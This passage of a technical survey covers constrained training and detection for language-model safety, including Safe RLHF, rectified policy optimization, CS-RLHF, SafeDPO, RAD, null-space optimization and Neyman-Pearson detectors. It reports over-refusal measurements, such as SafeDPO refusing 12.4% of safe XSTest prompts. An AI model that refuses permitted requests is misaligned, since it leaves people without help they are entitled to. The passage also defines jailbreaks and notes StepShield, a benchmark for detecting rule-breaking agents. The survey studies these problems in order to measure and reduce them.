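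*Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) extends projection to diffusion models that generate text or molecules. At each step, the method looks for the smallest change in the model's probabilities that makes the most likely sequence obey a rule. The rule can be a logical condition, such as the absence of certain toxic structures in a molecule. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a paragraph would help someone commit a crime, so a rule against such text would have to rely on a classifier's score.

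When a constraint relies on a classifier's harm score, a method can guarantee at most that the score stays below a cut-off. The classifier's usual error rate may also underestimate its errors on corrected samples, because the corrections change each rejected sample just enough for the classifier to accept it. Some of those samples will have become harmless, but others will still be harmful in ways the classifier misses. Developers can check for these with human reviewers or with a second classifier that was not used in the corrections, provided that it detects the same kind of harm well.

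## Training a model to avoid harm under a constraint

Dai and colleagues brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models in 2023. Their method, Safe RLHF, maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping the average score from a cost model below a limit. Later methods change what the limit applies to, replace the Lagrange multiplier, or omit the cost model.

### Safe RLHF

Judging helpfulness and harm separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall ranking, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they ranked the two separately.

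The cost model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let $y_1$ be the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and $y_2$ the other. Each also has a label s, which is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_1C(y_1)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_2C(y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

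The ranking term falls as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. The label terms fall as the costs of harmful answers rise above zero and those of harmless answers drop below it. Both kinds of term matter, and training improved harmlessness much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

A cost model trained on data from the whole project matched the annotators' safety labels on 86% of test answers and their rankings on 70%. Any limit on its scores is subject to those errors.

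During training, the multiplier follows

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-\tau),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs, τ is the limit and α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to react. Suppose α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit. One update then raises a multiplier of 1 by about 0.08, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0008. After a long period well inside the limit, the multiplier may respond slowly when harmful answers return.

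Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each round they collected and labeled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the assistant. From the second round on, they added prompts from red teaming and tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also compared answers from different models side by side. The final model's Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

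These gains reflect the whole procedure, because the data, the prompts and the limit all changed between rounds. To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues also trained models on $r-\nu C$ with ν fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations of the answers, values of 0.5 or less reduced safety too much, and values of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

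The result shows that a good weight is hard to guess, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that works. Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. As with DiveR-CT, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would set the same trade-off at the end of training, so Safe RLHF's advantage must come from finding a suitable weight or from varying it during training.

### Counting only the violations

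An average limit lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer, because the constraint already held.

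Their remedy, rectified policy optimization, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,C(x,y))\bigr].$$

If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of +5, their ordinary average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0. The rectified average, which counts negative costs as 0, is +2.5. It can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so the method restores the per-output requirement that Dai and colleagues had dropped.

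In each batch, the program trains on helpfulness alone for answers that the cost model scores as safe. For the others it combines helpfulness and cost, with more weight on cost as λ grows. Unlike a multiplier, λ never falls, because a rectified cost can't be negative and so never leaves any slack. Peng and colleagues therefore set a maximum for λ. A real language model will almost always produce some violations, so with enough training λ should reach that maximum and stay there. The method then works like a fixed penalty on violations, and the developers' choice of maximum determines its strength.

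Peng and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights:

| Starting model | Training | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 | none | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
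| Llama 3.2 | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 | rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The rectified method did better on every measure. The cost model in the third column also guided the training, so GPT-4's ratings are more independent evidence. GPT-4 mostly rated answers to other prompts, which may explain part of the difference between the two columns. Although the method aims for zero violations, GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the best model's answers unsafe.

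### A fixed weight instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against multipliers altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps the weight λ fixed and applies it only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\bigr).$$

This resembles the rectified objective, but it takes the average before removing negative values, so the answers with costs of −10 and +5 would incur no penalty at a limit of 0. CS-RLHF uses costs between 0 and 1, which limits how much a harmless answer can offset a harmful one but doesn't prevent it. If harmless answers have a cost of 0.05, harmful ones have a cost of 0.9, and the limit is 0.5, up to 52% of answers can be harmful. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and consider a requirement on every answer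 too brittle to optimize.

They object that developers would have to tune the multiplier for individual prompts, that using multipliers guarantees feasibility only on average over the rounds of training, and that nobody can usefully average the weights of a large network from different rounds. The first objection is weak because an average constraint has a single multiplier for all prompts, which the program adjusts automatically.

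The objection about averages is stronger, because plain primal-dual training swings back and forth across the limit. But the augmented Lagrangian and optimistic updates reduce those swings. Their guarantees don't fully carry over to real networks, and neither does the theorem for CS-RLHF, which concerns the exact best solution of the penalized problem, a solution that training may not find.

According to the theorem, this solution exceeds the limit by at most ε if

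$$\lambda\ge\frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon},$$

where no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. The reasoning is that a larger violation would cost more than any reward could repay. The solution also earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, because every feasible policy avoids the penalty and was therefore available.

However, the proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a reward of at least zero, even though the theorem allows negative rewards. If rewards range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, a violation can gain up to $2R_{\max}$, so the weight has to be twice as large.

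Even without that correction, the required weight is impractical. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and costs from 0 to 1, keeping the excess below 0.01 would require a weight of 1,000. A weight of 30 would guarantee only that the excess stays below 0.33. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

A better argument for their approach is that, as with any linear penalty on the violation, the weight only has to be large enough, not exactly right, provided there is no duality gap. The results Dai and colleagues got with seven fixed weights don't count against this, because those weights applied to the whole cost and so kept rewarding extra safety once the cost was within the limit.

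Pandit and colleagues compared a weight that adapted between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. They tested both on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. With the adaptive weight, nearly half of the answers to jailbreaks scored below the 0.5 cut-off for harm. With the fixed weight, all answers did, but helpfulness fell sharply. Because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large, the comparison can't separate the effect of adapting the weight from the effect of its size.

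The loss of helpfulness is surprising, because a penalty on violations should have no effect once the average is within the limit. One possible cause is noise, since a single batch can exceed the limit by chance and trigger the full weight of 30. Pandit and colleagues also concede that the right weight depends on the task, so their method still needs some of the tuning they wanted to avoid.

### Better optimization or a better cost model?

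CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. Human evaluators compared answers to 1,172 prompts and judged CS-RLHF's more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. They judged CS-RLHF's more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times. On 120 jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The CS-RLHF cost model graded these answers, which could favor the model trained on its scores.

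Pandit and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new cost model from that of the fixed weight, and they leave this for future work. These results therefore don't show whether a fixed weight works better than a multiplier. A fair test would train a model with each method, using the same cost model, and compare their helpfulness at the same rate of harm.

The evidence about the cost model is more direct. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words, even in refusals that called a request dangerous or unethical. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the cost model classified only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. This result is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. Differences in the prompts, the version of the model or the scaling of its scores might explain the discrepancy.

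Pandit and colleagues also give a less convincing, theoretical reason for the errors. They imagine two harmless answers, one slightly worse than the other. The ranking pushes the worse answer's cost up, while its label pushes the cost below zero. They argue that rankings outnumber labels as the number of answers grows, since five answers have five labels but form ten pairs. In their calculation, when the better answer's cost is −0.9, the worse answer's cost ends up at about +0.1, so it counts as unsafe.

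But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels again for every pair, so the labels keep pace with the rankings. With equal weights, the worse answer's cost settles where

$$\sigma(C_2)=\sigma(C_1-C_2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_2=\tfrac{1}{2}C_1=-0.45,$$

which is still on the safe side. Here $C_1$ is the better answer's cost and $C_2$ the worse one's. The cost model may well overreact to certain words, but this example doesn't explain why.

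### Training without a cost model

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and repeated sampling from the model in training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of this by training on pairs of answers directly. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the other, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

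The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to its starting version, and the other answer less likely.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, added a safety limit to DPO that applies on average. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), their method adjusts the trade-off by dual gradient descent, so it still has a multiplier. Liu and colleagues report that it achieves much higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method does under the same safety constraint.

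Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, a team at LG AI Research, return to the requirement that every answer be harmless. They show that the ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}&\text{if }c(x,y)\le 0,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the starting model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and only the last is harmful. If all three are equally helpful, the ideal model gives the harmless answers with probabilities of 40% and 60% and never gives the harmful one. Such a model exists as long as the starting model has some chance of giving a harmless answer, which could be a refusal, to every prompt.

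SafeDPO trains towards this solution by changing the data. If the more helpful answer in a pair is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them so that the safe answer is preferred. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then runs ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs.

SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to widen the gap between safe and unsafe answers. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. But Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged, and most of the safety improvement occurred even with Δ set to zero. A very large margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

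In tests on models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, a cost model classified 95.5% to 97.9% of SafeDPO's answers as harmless. Five human annotators also rated two answers to each of 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497, with a much simpler procedure. The starting model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so both methods improved safety but greatly reduced helpfulness.

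The ideal solution never gives a harmful answer, but the trained models sometimes did. Training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and it covers only the kinds of answers in the data.

Kim and colleagues also measured needless refusals with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones. SACPO, one of the methods they compared, applies DPO in separate stages for helpfulness and safety.

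| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 85.5% | 0% |
| DPO without pairs that prefer an unsafe answer | 73.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 0% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that removing bad examples isn't enough and the model also has to learn which answers to avoid. SafeDPO was the only method that gave no harmful answers, but it refused nearly four times as often as Safe RLHF. None of these models would meet the company's limits of 1% harmful answers and 0.5% needless refusals. With only 200 unsafe prompts, even a model that gave no harmful answers could have a true harmful answer rate of up to about 1.5%.

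SafeDPO also has no limit on harm that the company could loosen. If a 12.4% refusal rate is too high, the company can change the labels, the data or the margin, but it can't set a 1% limit on harm and train the most helpful model within that limit.

Labels that distinguish only safe from unsafe can also hide where a model fails. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cat-DPO* that a model can look safe overall but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. They give each category its own constraint, with a margin that adapts during training. This addresses the problem of averaging over policy areas, but it requires enough labeled examples in every category.

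### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, keeps the cost model and the multiplier but compares the new model's full distribution of costs with the starting model's.

To turn this into a training signal, the program samples answers and estimates the cost at a series of positions in the line. An answer earns credit for each position whose cost it doesn't exceed, with more credit for positions where reducing the cost does more to help satisfy the constraint. A smooth approximation of the comparison between the lines lets the program calculate these credits.

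Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD with Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, using the same reward and cost models for both. They required an average improvement of 10 points from RAD and set Safe RLHF's cost limit at −10. These requirements were comparable because the starting model's average cost was close to 0.

| Training | Safe answers, by cost model |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
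| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weight on all answers | 92% |
| RAD, weight rising exponentially towards the worst answers | 96% |
| RAD, all weight on the worst answers | 97% |

RAD's benefit comes from weighting the tail. With equal weights, it did no better than Safe RLHF. This is unsurprising, because the improvements across the two lines, minus any deteriorations, equal the difference between the two average costs. Once the new model is no worse at any position, the equally weighted constraint therefore only limits the average cost.

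However, the version based only on the worst answers had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and its answers less often received the higher score from the reward model. The version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so it is the more attractive choice here.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two answers was less harmful. The exponential version won 28% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, tied 52% and lost 20%. With equal weights, RAD won 38% and lost 40%. The results support putting more weight on severe harms, but they come from one small model and three training runs per method.

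### Protecting general ability

In all these methods, helpfulness is part of the objective and harm is what training limits. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this around. They improve safety as much as possible while limiting how much general ability the model may lose:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(\theta)\ge A(\theta_0)-\epsilon.$$

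Here A is the model's general ability, $\theta_0$ is its starting version, and ε is the acceptable loss.

Measuring general ability at every step would be slow, so the method restricts how the weights can change. Most of a language model's weights form matrices that multiply lists of numbers passing through the network. Niu and colleagues ran the starting model on 1,000 general examples covering common sense, mathematics and code, and recorded the inputs K to each matrix W. A change Δ leaves the matrix's outputs on those examples unchanged if

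$$\Delta K=0,\qquad\text{because then}\qquad (W+\Delta)K=WK.$$

Changes that meet this condition make up the null space of the general examples, and the program projects every safety update onto it. Suppose one row of a matrix is (2, 1) and the second input is zero in all the general examples. An input of (3, 0) gives an output of 6. If the safety update to this row is (−1, 4), the projection reduces it to (0, 4), and the row becomes (2, 5). The input (3, 0) still gives 6, but an input of (1, 1), which might come from a harmful request, now gives 7 instead of 3.

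Projection is practical here because the condition applies directly to the weights. Few directions in a real network are completely unused, so the method also permits changes in directions that the general examples use very little. As a result, it only approximately preserves the model's outputs on those examples. The algorithm does not use the tolerance ε, so developers have to check afterwards how much ability the model lost.

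Niu and colleagues tested two models that had already received safety training. For each benchmark, the table shows the score before and after their method, followed by the score after Safe RLHF. HarmBench measures harmful answers, so lower is better. GSM8K and MATH are collections of mathematics problems, so higher is better.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Null-space method | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
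| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 75.4% | 76.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 13.8% | 0.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 74.8% | 75.1% | 44.6% |

The null-space method made both models safer with almost no loss of mathematical ability. Its results were weaker on SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 34% to 17% for Llama and from 42% to 20% for Qwen. Llama's score on an instruction-following test also fell by about 3 percentage points.

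In this comparison, Safe RLHF made both models less safe and less capable. Dai and colleagues had started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers about half the time, while these models were already fairly safe. The settings and data that improved Alpaca-7B may have undone some of the later models' training. The result suggests that reusing old settings and data on a newer model is risky, but it doesn't show that a limit on harm causes the damage.

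In the same study, reinforcement learning without any protection for general ability improved safety but reduced that ability. The usual fixed penalty on drift from the starting model preserved ability but weakened the safety gains. The null-space constraint did well on both, probably because it blocks only changes that affect the general examples, whereas the penalty discourages all changes. None of the seven ability benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests, so the company would have to test for those separately.

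### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same choice of what to constrain. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes only the loss on the worst changes to a picture, at some cost to accuracy on unchanged pictures. The constrained version also limits the loss on unchanged pictures:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\theta;x+\delta)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

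Here δ is a change to the picture x, and Δ is now the set of permitted changes. Developers can also reverse the problem, minimizing the ordinary loss under a limit on the worst-case loss. Suppose three classifiers have error rates of 5%, 12% and 20% on ordinary pictures, and 60%, 45% and 42% under attack. With a limit of 15% on ordinary errors, the second classifier is the most robust one that qualifies. With a limit of 43% on errors under attack, only the third qualifies.

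This is an example of semi-infinite constrained learning, in which a finite number of weights must satisfy infinitely many conditions. To keep the worst-case loss below a given value, the loss must stay below that value for every possible change to a picture, and there are infinitely many such changes. Robey, Chamon and colleagues took this approach in 2021. Their program searched for damaging changes by random sampling, trained the classifier on them, and used a multiplier to keep the ordinary loss within its limit. It eased the trade-off between accuracy on unchanged pictures and accuracy on altered ones in tests on standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs. A year later, they relaxed the worst-case requirement in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*.

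## Building detectors with a limit on false alarms

Training rarely removes every harmful answer, so developers also use detectors to catch harm. These detectors are well suited to the Neyman-Pearson approach, which minimizes misses while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a limit α. Developers can meet almost any limit by moving the cut-off on a detector's scores. It is harder to find a score that still catches most harm at a strict cut-off, and to show that the limit holds.

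### Why the best rule is a cut-off

Suppose requests come in four kinds, and developers know how common each kind is among harmless and harmful requests:

| Kind of request | Share of harmless requests | Share of harmful requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 50% | 250 |
| B | 0.8% | 40% | 50 |
| C | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| D | 90% | 1% | 0.01 |

The likelihood ratio divides the harmful share by the harmless share:

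$$L(x)=\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(x)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(x)}.$$

The detector should first flag the kinds of request with the highest ratios, because flagging them catches the most harm per false alarm. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, flagging A and B uses the whole allowance and catches 90% of harmful requests. Flagging part of C instead would use the same allowance and catch only 1%.

This works in general by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* restates. The best rule flags everything with a ratio above some cut-off k and nothing below it, and may have to flag items exactly at the cut-off at random. With a limit of 0.6%, for example, the best rule flags all of A and a random half of B, and catches 70% of harmful requests.

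Minimizing total error also leads to a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but the frequencies of the two classes determine where it lies. The detector flags a request only if

$$L(x)>\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})}.$$

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this cut-off is 9,999, and the detector doesn't flag even A. Both approaches rank requests in the same order and differ only in how far down the ranking they flag. If harm becomes more common, the total-error cut-off falls, but the Neyman-Pearson cut-off doesn't change.

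In practice, developers don't know the two distributions. They could try to estimate the ratio from examples, but Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) warn in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* that this can be infeasible for data with many dimensions. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is large for text.

Developers therefore train a classifier and use its score instead of the likelihood ratio. The score only has to rank requests in the same order as the ratio. A classifier that accurately estimates the probability of harm does this, because that probability rises with the ratio.

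Once the score is fixed, choosing the cut-off doesn't require any harmful examples, because the best cut-off is the lowest one that meets the limit on false alarms. Training the score is harder. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that for most families of classifiers, the excess miss rate shrinks, in the worst case, only with the square root of the number of harmful examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

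### Choosing the cut-off from harmless examples

The obvious way to limit false alarms to 1% is to score 1,000 harmless requests that the classifier never trained on and choose a cut-off that exactly ten of them exceed. The observed false-alarm rate is then 1%, but the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated datasets and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers met the limit, and cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) estimates a risk of around 50% that methods controlling the false-alarm rate only on average will exceed the limit.

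A stricter cut-off reduces that risk. The strictest choice is the highest score among n harmless examples. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed 1% only if all n examples happen to come from the lower-scoring 99% of harmless requests. The chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so 95% confidence requires

$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

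The minimum is therefore 299 examples. With 298 the risk is 5.004%, and with 299 it is 4.95%.

With more examples, developers can let a few of them score above the cut-off. Suppose they set aside the r highest of n scores and use the next-highest as the cut-off. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is then at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i},$$

which is the chance that no more than r of the n examples come from the highest-scoring share α of harmless requests. Developers choose the largest r that keeps this below 5%. For a limit of 1%, the formula gives:

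| Harmless examples held out | How many may score above the cut-off | Average true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

With only 299 examples, the detector's false-alarm rate averages a third of the limit, so it misses more harm than necessary. A larger sample allows a less cautious cut-off with the same confidence.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and that future harmless requests come from the same distribution. It also covers only one detector, so if a team tries 20 detectors on the same examples and keeps the one that looks best, the 95% guarantee no longer applies to that detector. Updating the model that a detector reads can also shift the detector's false-alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem.

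The same arithmetic applies to a limit on misses, except that developers then need held-out harmful examples, which are usually scarcer. *NP-ROC* covers the prediction of state-led mass killings, where misses matter more than false alarms. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, too few to guarantee a strict limit. The analysis suggested that forecasters who accept false alarms in up to 40% of peaceful cases could promise, with 90% confidence, to miss no more than about 20% of killings.

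Developers also have to count errors at the cut-off they use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 classifiers meant to guard AI agents. The original software had estimated their error rates by interpolating between other cut-offs. For one classifier, it gave a false-alarm rate of 50%, but a direct count found 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

### When harm is rare

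A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. But suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. The detector then raises

$$0.01\times 999{,}900=9{,}999\ \text{false alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.90\times 100=90\ \text{true ones}.$$

Only about one alert in 112 is correct. The detector still meets its limit, which caps the share of harmless requests it flags, not the share of alerts that are wrong.

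For half of the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes at least 33,000 harmless examples, more than a hundred times as many as confirming a rate of 1%.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that break their rules, shows how much the share of correct alerts depends on how common harm is. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were harmful. A language-model detector caught 95.4% of them and raised false alarms on 5.6% of harmless cases, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% but raised false alarms on 78% of harmless cases, so only about 9% of its alerts were correct. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, the language-model detector, with the same error rates, would be correct in only about one alert in 590.

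Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert does. If it blocks the request, the detector in the million-request example refuses 9,999 harmless requests, about twice as many as the company's 0.5% limit allows. If it only triggers a closer look, as in the layered guardrail that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a false alarm mostly just uses extra computing time. If a second check confirms 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones remain. Real detectors will probably do worse, because a harmless request with alarming wording may trigger both checks.

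### Learning from unlabeled data

Some detectors look for unfamiliar inputs rather than harmful ones. For example, an image classifier trained only on vehicles should reject a picture of a deer instead of labeling it a car. Developers have plenty of familiar pictures, but they can't collect examples of everything unfamiliar.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, use the unlabeled pictures that a classifier receives after deployment. These "wild" data are a mixture, with an unknown share π of unfamiliar pictures. Their method, WOODS, solves

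$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\;&P_{\text{wild}}(\text{accepted as familiar})\\ \text{subject to}\;&P_{\text{familiar}}(\text{flagged as unfamiliar})\le\alpha,\\ &P_{\text{familiar}}(\text{assigned to the wrong class})\le\tau.\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint limits false alarms. The second keeps the classifier accurate at its original job, since the same network does both.

It may seem odd to minimize the share of all wild pictures that the detector accepts, when most of them may be familiar. If F is the false-alarm rate and M is the miss rate, that share is

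$$(1-\pi)(1-F)+\pi M.$$

Without a limit on F, the detector would flag everything. Once F is at its limit, the detector can lower the accepted share only by missing fewer unfamiliar pictures. For example, if π is 10% and F is 5%, cutting the miss rate from 20% to 10% lowers the accepted share from 87.5% to 86.5%. The training program can use that difference without knowing which pictures are unfamiliar.

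The signal weakens as unfamiliar pictures become rarer. If π were 1%, the same improvement would change the accepted share by only 0.1 percentage points. The theoretical bound on the method's excess miss rate therefore grows in proportion to 1/π.

WOODS scores each picture by its energy:

$$E_\theta(x)=-\log\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x)},$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class j. If two classes have scores of 6 and 0, the energy is about −6.0. If both have scores of −3, so that neither class fits, the energy is about +2.3. The detector flags pictures with energy above zero.

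Because counts have no useful gradient, training replaces them with the smooth function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With m wild pictures $\tilde x_i$ and n familiar ones $x_j$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma\bigl(-wE_\theta(\tilde x_i)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma\bigl(wE_\theta(x_j)\bigr)\le\alpha,\quad\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_j)\le\tau.$$

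Here w controls how sharply σ changes near the cut-off, and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1, the argument about the accepted share also holds for the smooth version. In the experiments, τ was twice the original classifier's loss, so the second constraint limited the drop in accuracy only indirectly.

Training uses the augmented Lagrangian method. During each pass through the data, the program keeps the multipliers fixed and takes gradient steps on batches of familiar and wild pictures. At the end of the pass, it measures both constraints and updates their multipliers. If a constraint exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, the program also multiplies that constraint's penalty coefficient by 1.1 or 1.5.

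Katz-Samuels and colleagues set both the false-alarm limit and the tolerance to 0.05, so the smoothed false-alarm rate could reach 0.10 before the penalty coefficient grew. They report that training satisfied the constraint within this tolerance, but this is a weak check because the tolerance is as large as the limit.

### How well WOODS worked

Research on unfamiliar inputs usually treats familiar items as the positives, so the "false positive rate" that Katz-Samuels and colleagues report is a miss rate in the terms used here. Their main measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector lets through when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. To calculate it, evaluators replace the trained cut-off of zero with one that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. FPR95 therefore shows how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, but not whether the trained detector met its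 false-alarm limit.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, for the familiar pictures and five other collections for the unfamiliar ones. One-tenth of the wild data was unfamiliar and came from the same collection as the unfamiliar test pictures. On average, WOODS missed 11.53% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 18.89% for Outlier Exposure, which uses a fixed penalty to make the classifier less confident about outliers. WOODS also kept more accuracy on familiar pictures, 74.8% against 71.7%, starting from a classifier with 76.0%. The best method without wild data missed 59.63% of unfamiliar pictures.

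This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. Outlier Exposure is designed for a clean set of outliers, and here 90% of its "outliers" were familiar pictures. The two methods also train different scores.

A harder test used one collection of random images as the unfamiliar part of the wild data and the five other collections for testing. Averaging the published miss rates over those five gives:

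| Unfamiliar share of wild data | Outlier Exposure | Energy with a fixed penalty | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| 20% | 64.7% | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 46.6% |

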